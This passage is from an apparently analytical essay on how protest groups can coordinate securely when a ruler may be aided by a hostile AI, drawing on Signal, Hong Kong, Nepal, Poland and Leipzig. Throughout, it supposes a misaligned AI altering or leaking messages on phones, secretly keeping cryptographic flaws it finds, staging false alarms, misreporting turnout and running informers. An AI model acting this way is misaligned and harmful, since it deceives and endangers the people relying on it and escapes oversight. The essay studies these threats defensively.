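Signatures make it harder for a group to betray its allies and get away with it. In the earlier example with 10 forged promises in every 100, a group that took a bribe could blame a forger for its absence. If every promise needs a valid signature, readers can throw out the 10 forgeries before Friday. Of the remaining 90 groups, 81 come and the other 9 have broken their word. B can then end its alliance with a traitor without punishing an innocent ally, as Weingast's solution requires. The traitor's best remaining excuse is that somebody stole its key.

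A signed promise to resist can also be used as evidence against the person who signed it. If police seize A's phone, they can prove to a court what B agreed to do. Signal's designers chose to avoid this. In a conversation between two people, Signal authenticates each message with a code computed from a secret that both phones share. A knows that B sent the message because A didn't, but the code can't prove this to anyone else, because A's phone could have produced it too. A ruler who doesn't care about proof will punish B anyway. The lack of proof also means that A can't pass B's promise on to a third group as the generals pass on signed orders. An opposition therefore can't have promises that its members can deny and that allies can also verify at second hand.

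### Tampering on the device

Suppose an assistant on B's phone softens "we will be at the gate" to "we hope to be at the gate" before B presses send. B's phone signs and encrypts the softer sentence, and A's phone decrypts it and finds the signature valid. The cryptography has worked as designed, because it guarantees that the message A's phone receives is the one that left B's endpoint, the device and software on which B wrote it. An assistant on A's phone could also soften the message after decryption, by showing A a summary.

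Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, has repeatedly warned about such access. She told a conference in Helsinki that an agent acting for a user would need that person's Signal contacts and messages, and that "access is an attack vector", according to Fortune's *AI agents are an existential threat to secure messaging* (2025). In a January 2026 Bloomberg interview, covered by The Star's *AI agents ‘perilous’ for secure apps such as Signal, Whittaker says* (2026), she added that any data an agent stores is also at greater risk. CyberInsider's *Signal president warns AI agents are making encryption irrelevant* explains that she objects to agents built into operating systems because they bypass encryption, and does not dispute the mathematics behind it.

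Whittaker runs an app whose appeal depends on privacy, and she was describing a risk, not an actual case of an agent tampering with someone's messages. Her argument holds regardless of how often this has happened, because any software that can read the screen and type for the user can do what the user can do.

A hostile assistant on any one member's phone can also expose a whole group's conversation. If each phone has a 10 percent chance of running one, the chance of exposure is 65 percent for a group of ten and 96 percent for a group of thirty. Members can reduce the risk by keeping a separate phone with no assistant on it, but everyone has to do so. Altering messages is harder for the AI than reading them, because it must control the phone of the person whose words it wants to change.

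Signatures also can't show that an account has been stolen or borrowed. A signature identifies a key, and anyone holding B's unlocked phone can use B's key. If police arrest B and seize the phone while it is unlocked, they can send messages as B that pass every check.

Encrypted messaging also leaves a record of who contacts whom. Suppose the members of two groups write mostly within their own group, but one woman writes to people in both every evening. Anyone who sees this pattern can guess that she links the groups, without reading a word. An AI could use such patterns to find many of the few organisers worth interfering with. Apps differ in how much of this information they keep, but any assistant with permission can read a phone's contact list.

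### Can AI break the cryptography itself?

AI systems have begun to find weaknesses in cryptography. In November 2026, Google DeepMind and outside cryptographers published two papers on RSA with 1,024-bit keys. According to *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian account of the work, two AI agents took under four days to repeat a laboratory attack that forges a signature. They used the equivalent of one processor core running for 391 years, compared with 1,380 years for an earlier team.

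The attacker first has to get the signing device to answer about four billion requests, and never learns the secret key. The agents tested the method on a software imitation of the device. The other paper describes a way to factor each additional 1,024-bit key with about one-thirtieth of the work, after preparation that takes about as much work as breaking one key. Nobody has implemented it. Neither method threatens longer keys, and Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, likewise describes keys of 2,048 bits or more as secure.

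Current messaging apps don't depend on 1,024-bit RSA. Signal uses elliptic-curve cryptography, and WhatsApp uses Signal's protocol. Telegram identifies its servers with RSA, but with 2,048-bit keys. RSA matters more for anonymous credentials. Ferreira (2026), in *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, names privacy services run by Apple and Cloudflare as possible targets of a September attack, but says it isn't very practical yet. Some anonymous credentials require the issuer to sign data it can't see, which is the kind of request these attacks exploit. An issuer that gave each person a single credential would be in little danger, because it would notice the attack long before it had answered four billion requests.

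In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, disclosed that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement doesn't name the affected systems. It describes no immediate threat to the public and says that the US government's new post-quantum standards, designed to resist future quantum computers, don't share the weaknesses. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Google and Mozilla had announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve.

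Anthropic had also published a theoretical attack on lattices, the mathematics behind those post-quantum standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who saw the results early, judged that the attack would need a large quantum computer and far more computation than older attacks that are already impractical. The group advised people to keep moving to the new standards and to combine systems based on different mathematics, so one discovery can't break both.

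Signal already combines lattice cryptography with elliptic curves to keep messages secret. According to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* (2026), by 5 December nobody had publicly broken any encryption in use, and the main danger for ordinary users is that somebody records their messages now and decrypts them later. Signal mostly protects against this. But when it introduced the combination in 2023, it still relied on elliptic curves alone to check who was at the other end.

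Secrecy has to last longer than authentication. A forger who works out B's key next year will be too late to send A a false promise for this Friday, but someone who decrypts this week's messages next year can still punish everybody who wrote them.

New signature systems may have flaws too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how researchers used a Claude model to significantly weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature system that no live service depended on. In all these cases, people learned of the weakness because the researchers reported it. A misaligned AI that found one on its own would have good reason to keep it secret. For now, though, an AI that wanted to read or change a few organisers' messages would find it much easier to hack their phones than to break the cryptography.

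### What protesters in Hong Kong used

People under pressure don't always choose the channel with the strongest guarantees. For *Collective Information Security in Large-Scale Urban Protests*, Albrecht, Jensen and colleagues (2021) interviewed 11 people who had joined the Hong Kong protests that began in 2019 against a proposed law allowing extradition to mainland China. All of them used Telegram, and most thought it was the safest choice for groups. Telegram's group chats had no end-to-end encryption, so the company could read messages on its servers. One interviewee wrongly believed that users could turn on end-to-end encryption for group chats.

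Several protesters knew about Signal, but few used it. At the time, Signal showed a user's phone number to contacts, which made no sense to people who covered their faces in the street. Signal group administrators also couldn't delete messages from the phone of a member the police had arrested. Telegram let users hide their numbers and let administrators delete messages from a seized phone, although deletion works only while the phone stays connected.

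Protesters used public Telegram groups, some with 50,000 members, to spread news and vote on where to go next. Everyone assumed that the police were reading these groups, and several interviewees described attempts to disrupt them from inside. Several thousand people might vote in a poll, but nobody could tell who they were, and protesters rarely all followed the winning option. The discussion forum LIHKG had a crude personhood check, since it accepted only people with an email address from a Hong Kong provider.

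More sensitive plans went to groups of about 5 to 30 people. These groups usually admitted newcomers only after members had met them and worked alongside them at protests, sometimes for months. Members were checking newcomers' identity and also their loyalty, which a digital signature can't verify.

They also treated silence as a warning. Some protesters scheduled a message before going out and cancelled it when they came home, so if it arrived, the group knew that something had happened to them. In other groups, somebody who stayed behind texted friends at the protest every hour to ask whether they were safe. If a friend didn't reply within two or three hours, the group assumed an arrest and could then remove the missing member and delete the group's messages. An AI that held back the replies could cause a group to remove a member who was safe.

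In one scheme for giving protesters lifts, drivers sent their licence details to a group's administrators, who matched them with people needing a ride. Undercover police officers passed this vetting by posing as drivers, and arrested some passengers. Checking licences did not reveal drivers' intentions, and checking digital signatures would not have either.

The researchers approached more than 60 people to find these 11, and those who felt they knew too little about technology tended to decline. Protesters in general were probably less careful than the ones who agreed to talk.

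### Downloads of mesh apps and evidence of use

A mesh app sends messages from phone to phone by Bluetooth, so it works when the internet is down and doesn't need a company's server to carry the text. In September 2019, Forbes reported that use of one such app, Bridgefy, had risen 3,685 percent during the Hong Kong protests. *Mesh Messaging in Large-scale Protests*, by Albrecht, Blasco and colleagues, cites that report as background to its own tests. Most of the 11 interviewees had heard of Bridgefy, but none had used it successfully. "It just doesn't work," said one. Interviewees who had never been on the front line believed the app was more widely used than front-line interviewees did.

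A large percentage increase can start from almost nothing, and a download may show only that someone was worried about losing the network. Protesters in Hong Kong used hand signals when a million people in one area overloaded the phone system. Circling the arms above the head meant the front line needed helmets.

Distance is one reason a mesh may fail. If each hop from phone to phone succeeds 95 percent of the time, a message sent along a single chain has a 60 percent chance of surviving ten hops and less than a 1/3 chance of surviving 22. Sending copies along several chains improves the odds but uses more of the crowded radio spectrum. *Amigo* (Inyangson, Radway and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers had tested earlier mesh networks in unrealistically easy conditions, without the interference and constant movement of a real protest.

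Bridgefy was also unsafe when it did work. The 2021 analysis found that outsiders could track its users and that it offered no authenticity and no effective secrecy, so a forger could have sent messages in a protester's name. Its developers responded by adopting Signal's protocol and kept advertising the app to people at risk. Albrecht, Eikenberg and Paterson then showed in *Breaking Bridgefy, again* that an attacker could still read private messages, because the app used the protocol badly and left a gap between checking the recipient and encrypting the text. Finn's guide to mesh apps for Reporters Without Borders nevertheless lists Bridgefy and describes its encryption as the same as Signal's.

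### Discord and Bitchat in Nepal

In September 2025, Nepal's government blocked 26 social media and messaging platforms, and young people already angry about corruption protested in the streets. Police killed 19 of them on the first day, and the prime minister resigned the next day. Users of Discord, a chat service popular with video gamers, then gathered on a server with more than 100,000 members to debate who should lead an interim government. They voted for Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, and she took office within days.

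The developers of Bitchat, a mesh app from Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey, reported nearly 50,000 downloads in Nepal on a single day. Dorsey had released it only two months earlier, with a warning that no outside expert had reviewed its security. The government had blocked platforms without shutting down the internet, so people could still use ordinary services through a VPN and had less need for a mesh app. Bitchat may have helped some people, but the downloads don't show that it did, and nobody can count the messages sent over Bluetooth because there is no central server.

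The case for Discord is much better, because many people watched the debate and the vote as they happened. But the vote came after the government had fallen, and Karki's appointment also required talks with the president and the army. The server had few of the guarantees in the table. Discord could read the server's text channels, and anyone with an invitation could join, including people abroad and people with several accounts.

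Telegram and Discord were useful in these protests because huge numbers of people could join quickly, and because the governments that the protesters opposed did not control the companies. The companies' independence from those governments protected the messages better than the apps' cryptography did, but it would not protect them against a misaligned AI working inside the company or on the protesters' own phones.

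## Offline channels and how far they can reach

An AI on someone's phone can change a message before the app encrypts it. People can avoid this by talking in person. Long before they had phones, people organised revolts through meetings, couriers, print and public gatherings. Later they also used analogue radio, which broadcasts sound without digital processing. These channels can carry messages without software, but most are slower than a phone, and all of them expose somebody to informers or the police.

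| Channel | Reach | Speed | Proof of sender | Exposure to informers | Power to create common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private meeting | A roomful | Instant, but slow to arrange | Strong among people who know one another | Low in a small group, but one informer hears everything | High, but only in the room |
| Courier | One recipient at a time | Hours or days | Good if the recipient knows the courier | The ruler can follow, arrest or bribe the courier | Low |
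| Print | Thousands or more | Days | Weak without a signature that readers can check | High for printers and distributors, lower for readers | Some if people read it together, little if they read it alone |
| Analogue radio | A city | Instant | Weak, since AI can clone a familiar voice | Few people need to know, but police can locate the transmitter | Some, since everyone hears it at once but can't see who else is listening |
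| Public gathering | Up to hundreds of thousands | Instant once people arrive | Strong for speakers the crowd can see | Complete, since anyone can come and watch | Highest |

Nobody has compared how well these channels would withstand a hostile AI, so the ratings are inferences from how each channel works and how people have used it.

### Why an assembly creates common knowledge

Suppose A and B stand in the same square while B's leader promises to be at the palace gate at noon on Friday. The promise becomes common knowledge at once, like the crier's news in the market, because each group can see the other listening. Nobody needs to send a confirmation, as the two generals do. An AI also can't give the two groups different versions of the speech, which is part of why the public ceremonies Chwe studied are so useful for coordination.

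Two people who communicate by courier face the two generals' problem, because neither can be sure that their last message arrived. A leaflet on a factory noticeboard helps people coordinate more than one in a letterbox, because workers can see one another reading it. Radio reaches all its listeners at the same moment, but someone listening alone doesn't know whether the neighbours have tuned in. A station could partly solve this by asking listeners to switch their lights off and on after the broadcast, so that neighbours can see who was listening.

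Invented members can't attend a protest in person. Attending an illegal gathering is also risky, so it is better evidence of commitment than an online promise. However, the ruler can send real people to the gathering, and meeting in person doesn't remove the motive of a group that has taken a bribe.

### How far a message can travel by word of mouth

Suppose one person tells ten people about a protest, each of them tells ten more who haven't heard, and so on. If each step takes a day, the news reaches about 1.1 million people in six days.

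In practice, people's acquaintances overlap, which slows the spread. If each person tells ten people but only five of them haven't already heard the news, six steps reach fewer than 20,000 people.

The message can also change. If each person passes it on correctly with probability 0.98, it is still correct after six steps with probability 0.98⁶, or about 0.89. Of the million people at the last step, about 114,000 would on average hear a wrong version. These people would be clustered, because one person's mistake is passed on to everyone further down the chain. If one of the first ten people says "nine" instead of "noon", more than 110,000 others may hear the wrong hour, and the people who turn up at nine may be few enough for the police to arrest. An AI could therefore do a lot of damage by misleading one early messenger.

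People can catch some errors by asking around. If someone hears the message through three unconnected chains and believes the majority, the chance of getting the right version rises from 89 to about 96 percent. But chains that began with the same mistaken messenger would all repeat the mistake.

A printed leaflet shows the last reader the same words as the first. If it also carries a digital signature, printed as a barcode, anyone with the right public key can check that nobody changed the text. The check needs a device that the AI doesn't control, because a compromised phone could display a false result. A printed name alone proves little, since a forger can copy it.

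The signature can't stop the police from seizing leaflets, and it can't prevent delay. If each of six handovers has a 2 percent chance of ending in a seizure, about 11 percent of the last readers get nothing. A leaflet that leaves the press on Sunday night and changes hands once a day reaches its last readers on Saturday, too late for a revolt on Friday.

A message that travels this far can't stay secret. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) reports that the Stasi listed 142,000 unofficial informers in the 1980s, or 0.84 percent of East Germany's population. If informers were spread evenly and each person told ten others, the chance of telling at least one informer would be 8 percent after one step, 60 percent after two and nearly 100 percent after three. The chance would be higher among the Stasi's targets, because officers picked informers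 for their contacts. A message for a whole city should therefore contain only what the ruler can safely learn, such as a time and a place, and not the organisers' names.

### Print and radio in Poland

People in the Soviet bloc often copied banned writing on typewriters and passed it to readers they trusted, a practice called samizdat, Russian for "self-publishing". Retyping, like word of mouth, can introduce mistakes. Polish publishers increasingly printed their texts instead, which gave every reader the same version.

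Poland's underground press grew quickly when the government's control weakened. The Polish parliament's Sejm Library (2019) reports that about 400 new unlicensed journals started within a few months in 1980, the year workers founded the trade union Solidarity. Bibliographers have counted about 5,000 independent periodicals in all, according to Olaszek's study of *Tygodnik Mazowsze*, one of the leading underground papers. A press with this many titles is hard to shut down, but it may also be worse at creating common knowledge than one paper that everybody reads.

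Editors proved who they were by giving up their anonymity. Members of the Workers' Defence Committee, an opposition group founded in 1976, published their names, addresses and telephone numbers. Niemcy dla Solidarności's *Second circuit* recounts that most underground magazines soon named their editors too, and that this openness attracted readers and helpers. Readers who doubted an article could go and ask the editor, but the police also knew where to find the editor.

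The Polish government imposed martial law on 13 December 1981. It outlawed Solidarity, interned many of its activists and cut telephone and telex lines, as OSA Archivum's *All the Telephone and Telex Lines are Disconnected* describes. The opposition then had to rely more on channels that didn't pass through state exchanges.

One of these was illegal radio. Activists from Gdańsk made their first broadcast on 30 April 1982 from the roof of an apartment block in nearby Sopot, using a programme recorded in Warsaw. Encyklopedia Solidarności's *Radio „Solidarność” w Gdańsku* records that their first programme to reach the whole urban area lasted eight minutes, on 8 June. Pawnik's *Wrocław’s Battle for the Airwaves During Martial Law* reports that bulletins in Wrocław lasted from a few minutes to about a dozen, because longer broadcasts gave the security services more time to find the transmitter.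 Culture.pl describes a Radio Solidarity team that moved to a new place for each broadcast.

An eight-minute broadcast is long enough to announce a time and place, but not to settle an argument between two factions. An AI that controlled many radio receivers might locate a transmitter faster than the Polish police could, or broadcast a false programme in a cloned voice. People in Poland printed and broadcast on a large scale under a hostile government, but the record doesn't show how much this contributed to the government's fall in 1989.

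### Plans that need no message

People can also agree beforehand when and where to act, so that they don't depend on a message at the decisive moment. Sometimes they can coordinate even without agreeing beforehand. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they couldn't communicate with each other. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called this a focal point, an obvious choice that each person makes because they expect the other to make it.

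*Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann, 1997) uses a small model to show how much can depend on expectations alone. Ten people would each gain 1 if a regime fell, and it falls if at least three of them revolt. Each person who revolts loses some amount between 0 and 1, which only that person knows. A selfish person revolts if the chance that doing so decides the outcome is greater than the loss.

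Expectations in this model can settle at three levels. At the first, everyone expects the others to stay at home, so nobody joins. At the second, each person has a 3.6 percent chance of joining, and the revolt succeeds less than 0.5 percent of the time. At the third, each has a 28 percent chance of joining, and the revolt succeeds 57 percent of the time. The costs and rewards are the same at all three levels. Lohmann used the model to argue that people may protest without overestimating their own influence, but it could also help explain why a familiar time and place might matter. If a familiar time and place lead people to expect that more others will join, the group can move from the first level to the third.

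### Mondays in Leipzig

People in Leipzig, East Germany, had met at St Nicholas Church every Monday since the early 1980s to pray for peace. On 4 September 1989, about 1,200 people gathered there, some with banners demanding an open country, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*. From 25 September, people demonstrated in the city on thirteen Mondays in a row. Lohmann puts the peak at more than 300,000 people on 6 November, three days before the Berlin Wall fell.

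The prayers ended at six, and people walked from the church to a large square nearby, where others joined them. Nobody had to send out the time or place each week. A survey of Leipzig residents in *Dissident Groups, Personal Networks, and Spontaneous Cooperation* (Opp and Gern, 1993) suggests that friends did more to bring people out than opposition groups did. The leaders of Leipzig's new civic groups met on 24 September and scheduled their next meeting for 22 October. The country's leader, Erich Honecker, lost power before that meeting.

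Years of organising had helped make the prayers a meeting place. Dale, in *Of ‘Raisins’ and ‘Yeast’*, quotes a Stasi general who complained that the prayers "don't need to be organized any longer", and points to the words "any longer", which imply that they once did. Radical pastors and activists had spent years making the church a place where people could criticise the government. When church leaders gave in to pressure and tried to cancel the prayers in 1988, activists resisted. Early in 1989, people who had applied to leave the country turned the prayers into protests.

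Leipzig therefore supports the idea that a fixed time and place can replace a message, but it is only one case. The government was losing control for other reasons too. The survey took place a year later, and Lohmann points out that people who knew the revolution had succeeded may have misremembered how much influence they thought they had at the time. Leaflets, word of mouth and West German broadcasts also spread news of the opposition. Leaflets from the civic group New Forum gave the address of Bärbel Bohley, one of its founders, and 190 people visited her flat on one day.

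In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, Lohmann (1994) explains the growth of East Germany's Monday demonstrations as an informational cascade, in which people act on what they learn from others' actions and so give still more people something to learn from. The turnout each Monday showed East Germans how bad others thought the regime was, and this undermined the regime further.

But people who stayed away had to learn the turnout from somebody else, and the most famous figure was a guess. Newspapers and history books report that 70,000 people marched on 9 October, when a violent crackdown seemed likely. Opp (2012), in *Die Produktion historischer ›Tatsachen‹*, traces the number to a telephone call in which journalists in Berlin asked activists in the church office for an estimate. One activist suggested 50,000 and another 90,000, so they settled on 70,000. Opp and a colleague later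 used photographs to measure the area the crowd had filled, which was 41,500 square metres. At three or four people per square metre, the crowd numbered between 124,500 and 166,000.

The marchers could see that the crowd was enormous, while the rest of the country heard a figure about half the true one. In later weeks, the activists' contact in Berlin told them the number had to be higher than the previous Monday's. An AI that wrote the news could deliberately misstate turnout in whichever direction would keep more people at home.

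### If an AI learns the plan or stages the signal

The Stasi knew when and where the Leipzig crowds would gather, but the government still had to decide whether to attack them and, if so, find people willing to do it. An AI that learned of a plan for Friday could close the square, arrest the organisers on Thursday or offer a bribe that expired on Friday morning. A backup meeting place might help, but the more people know about it, the more likely the AI is to learn of it too.

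Some plans work better if the ruler knows them. Suppose groups A and B announce that if the ruler cancels an election, they will gather the next day. The ruler can prevent the gathering by holding the election, which is what the groups want. Weingast thought a constitution could deter rulers in this way by settling in advance which acts citizens should resist together.

Other signals are easy for an AI to stage. If the groups agree to gather when the phone network fails, the AI could shut it down on a day when the palace guard is ready for them. It could also make only A's phones show "no service", so that A goes to the square alone. False alarms would make the signal useless even without arrests. With a resistance threshold of 1/3, the groups do best to ignore alarms if fewer than one in three are genuine, so the AI needs to stage just over two false alarms for each real one.

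A good signal is therefore one that both groups can see without a phone and that is hard for the ruler to fake. Nobody can fake a date agreed in advance, but people may need to change their plans after setting it. If the ruler doubles the guard on Thursday, people who have agreed to act on Friday still need a way to call it off.

### What informers did to trust

Offline groups can avoid a compromised phone more easily than an informer among their members. Lichter and colleagues studied how Stasi informers affected trust by comparing counties on either side of district borders. Stasi district offices could choose how much to spy, so these counties could be similar in other ways but have very different numbers of informers. Simply comparing places with many and few informers wouldn't have isolated their effect, because the Stasi may have recruited more of them where people already distrusted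 one another.

In the study, an increase in informers of one standard deviation, or more than a third of the average, reduced people's trust in strangers by 0.1 standard deviations and a measure of reciprocal behaviour by 0.18. If half of all people would otherwise trust a stranger, a fall of 0.1 standard deviations would lower that share to about 46 percent. People from more heavily spied-on counties also took less part in politics.

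That effect is modest, but the researchers measured trust in 2003 and 2008, long after the Stasi had gone. They also compared heavier spying with lighter spying, so having any informers at all could have done more damage. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports an estimate of 189,000 informers in 1989, higher than the figure Lichter and colleagues give for the decade, so the size of the network is uncertain too.

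Yet the Leipzig crowds formed in one of the most closely watched societies in history. Opp and Gern found that expecting repression did not affect whether people joined. Marching with friends may require little trust in strangers.

The evidence that surveillance provokes resistance is weak. In *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, Hager and Krakowski (2022) argued that secret police in communist Poland led to protests by making people angry and giving them a reason to prove that they weren't informers. One dissident who was suspected of informing responded with a public hunger strike. But in a correction, Hager and Krakowski (2024) reported that their main causal estimate for protest had become much smaller and was no longer statistically significant. Their finding that surveillance reduced sabotage held up.

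### What an AI could still do offline

A phone in the room can give an AI information about a private meeting. If each of ten people has a 5 percent chance of forgetting to leave their phone at home, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will bring it. Leaving phones at home can also reveal the meeting, because an AI with location records might notice that ten phones stop moving every Tuesday at seven. Members could hide this pattern by leaving their phones at home on other evenings too.

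An AI could also pay people to report on meetings. The Stasi had about 85,000 regular employees in the 1980s, and its officers met their informers regularly. An AI could correspond with thousands of informers at once, compare their reports and pay them electronically, and they might not know who they were working for. It would still need informers the group trusted. An outsider might take months to win that trust, so bribing an existing member may be easier.

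An informer at a meeting can report what people say and can argue for giving up. But everyone there hears the same argument and can answer it, and the informer can't quietly tell different people different things, as an AI assistant on their phones could.

An AI can also influence a meeting where nobody has a phone, if people consulted it beforehand. Suppose nine people must judge whether the guard will be away on Friday, and each has a 70 percent chance of being right. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 90 percent of the time. If all nine have asked the same assistant, they are relying on a single opinion. If that assistant is hostile, they may all be wrong, and their agreement would make them more confident in the mistake.

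When someone says that B is losing its nerve, it would help if the others made a habit of asking whether that person spoke to B, heard it from a friend or read it in a summary. This won't catch every error, since people forget where they learned things, and an assistant may have influenced the friend as well.

### Combining channels before a crisis

No source tests which combination of channels would best withstand a hostile AI. The table is an inference from each channel's strengths and weaknesses.

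| Task | Main channel | What can go wrong | What can cover the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on a plan and compare keys | Small meeting without phones | It reaches few people | Signed leaflets |
| Tell a whole city | Signed leaflets | Police seize them or they arrive late | Encrypted messages and radio |
| Change the plan quickly | Encrypted messages | An AI delays them or alters them on a phone | Couriers who know the recipients |
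| Show people that others will act | Public gathering | People elsewhere depend on reports | Several independent counts, with photographs |

Two unreliable channels can work well together if they fail for different reasons. Suppose an AI blocks half of all encrypted messages, and one courier in ten never arrives. If organisers send everything both ways, only 5 percent of messages are lost. In the earlier plan that needed all ten people, someone who received the call would then estimate a 63 percent chance that the other nine had received it too. That chance would be 39 percent with couriers alone and far below 1 percent with encrypted messages alone.

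This calculation fails if the channels depend on each other. If organisers summon their couriers by phone, an AI that blocks the call stops both copies. Mesh apps have a similar weakness, because they run on phones that the AI may control.

Members also need a rule for messages that conflict. They could agree to keep to the plan unless a change arrives by two channels. A forged withdrawal on B's phone would then have no effect, but the AI could stop a genuine cancellation by blocking one of the channels. If a single warning were enough to cancel, one forgery could stop the revolt. Where a failed revolt means prison, people may still prefer to risk cancelling needlessly.

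Groups have to settle these rules while they can still meet and trust what they receive. A group that waits until it distrusts its phones may have to use them to arrange its first meeting. Members need to compare keys, choose couriers, agree on a meeting place and a backup, and decide what to do if a message doesn't come. They also need paper, printing equipment and people who know how to use it. The 400 Polish journals started more than a year before martial law, and the Leipzig prayers had been going for most of a decade before the crowds arrived.
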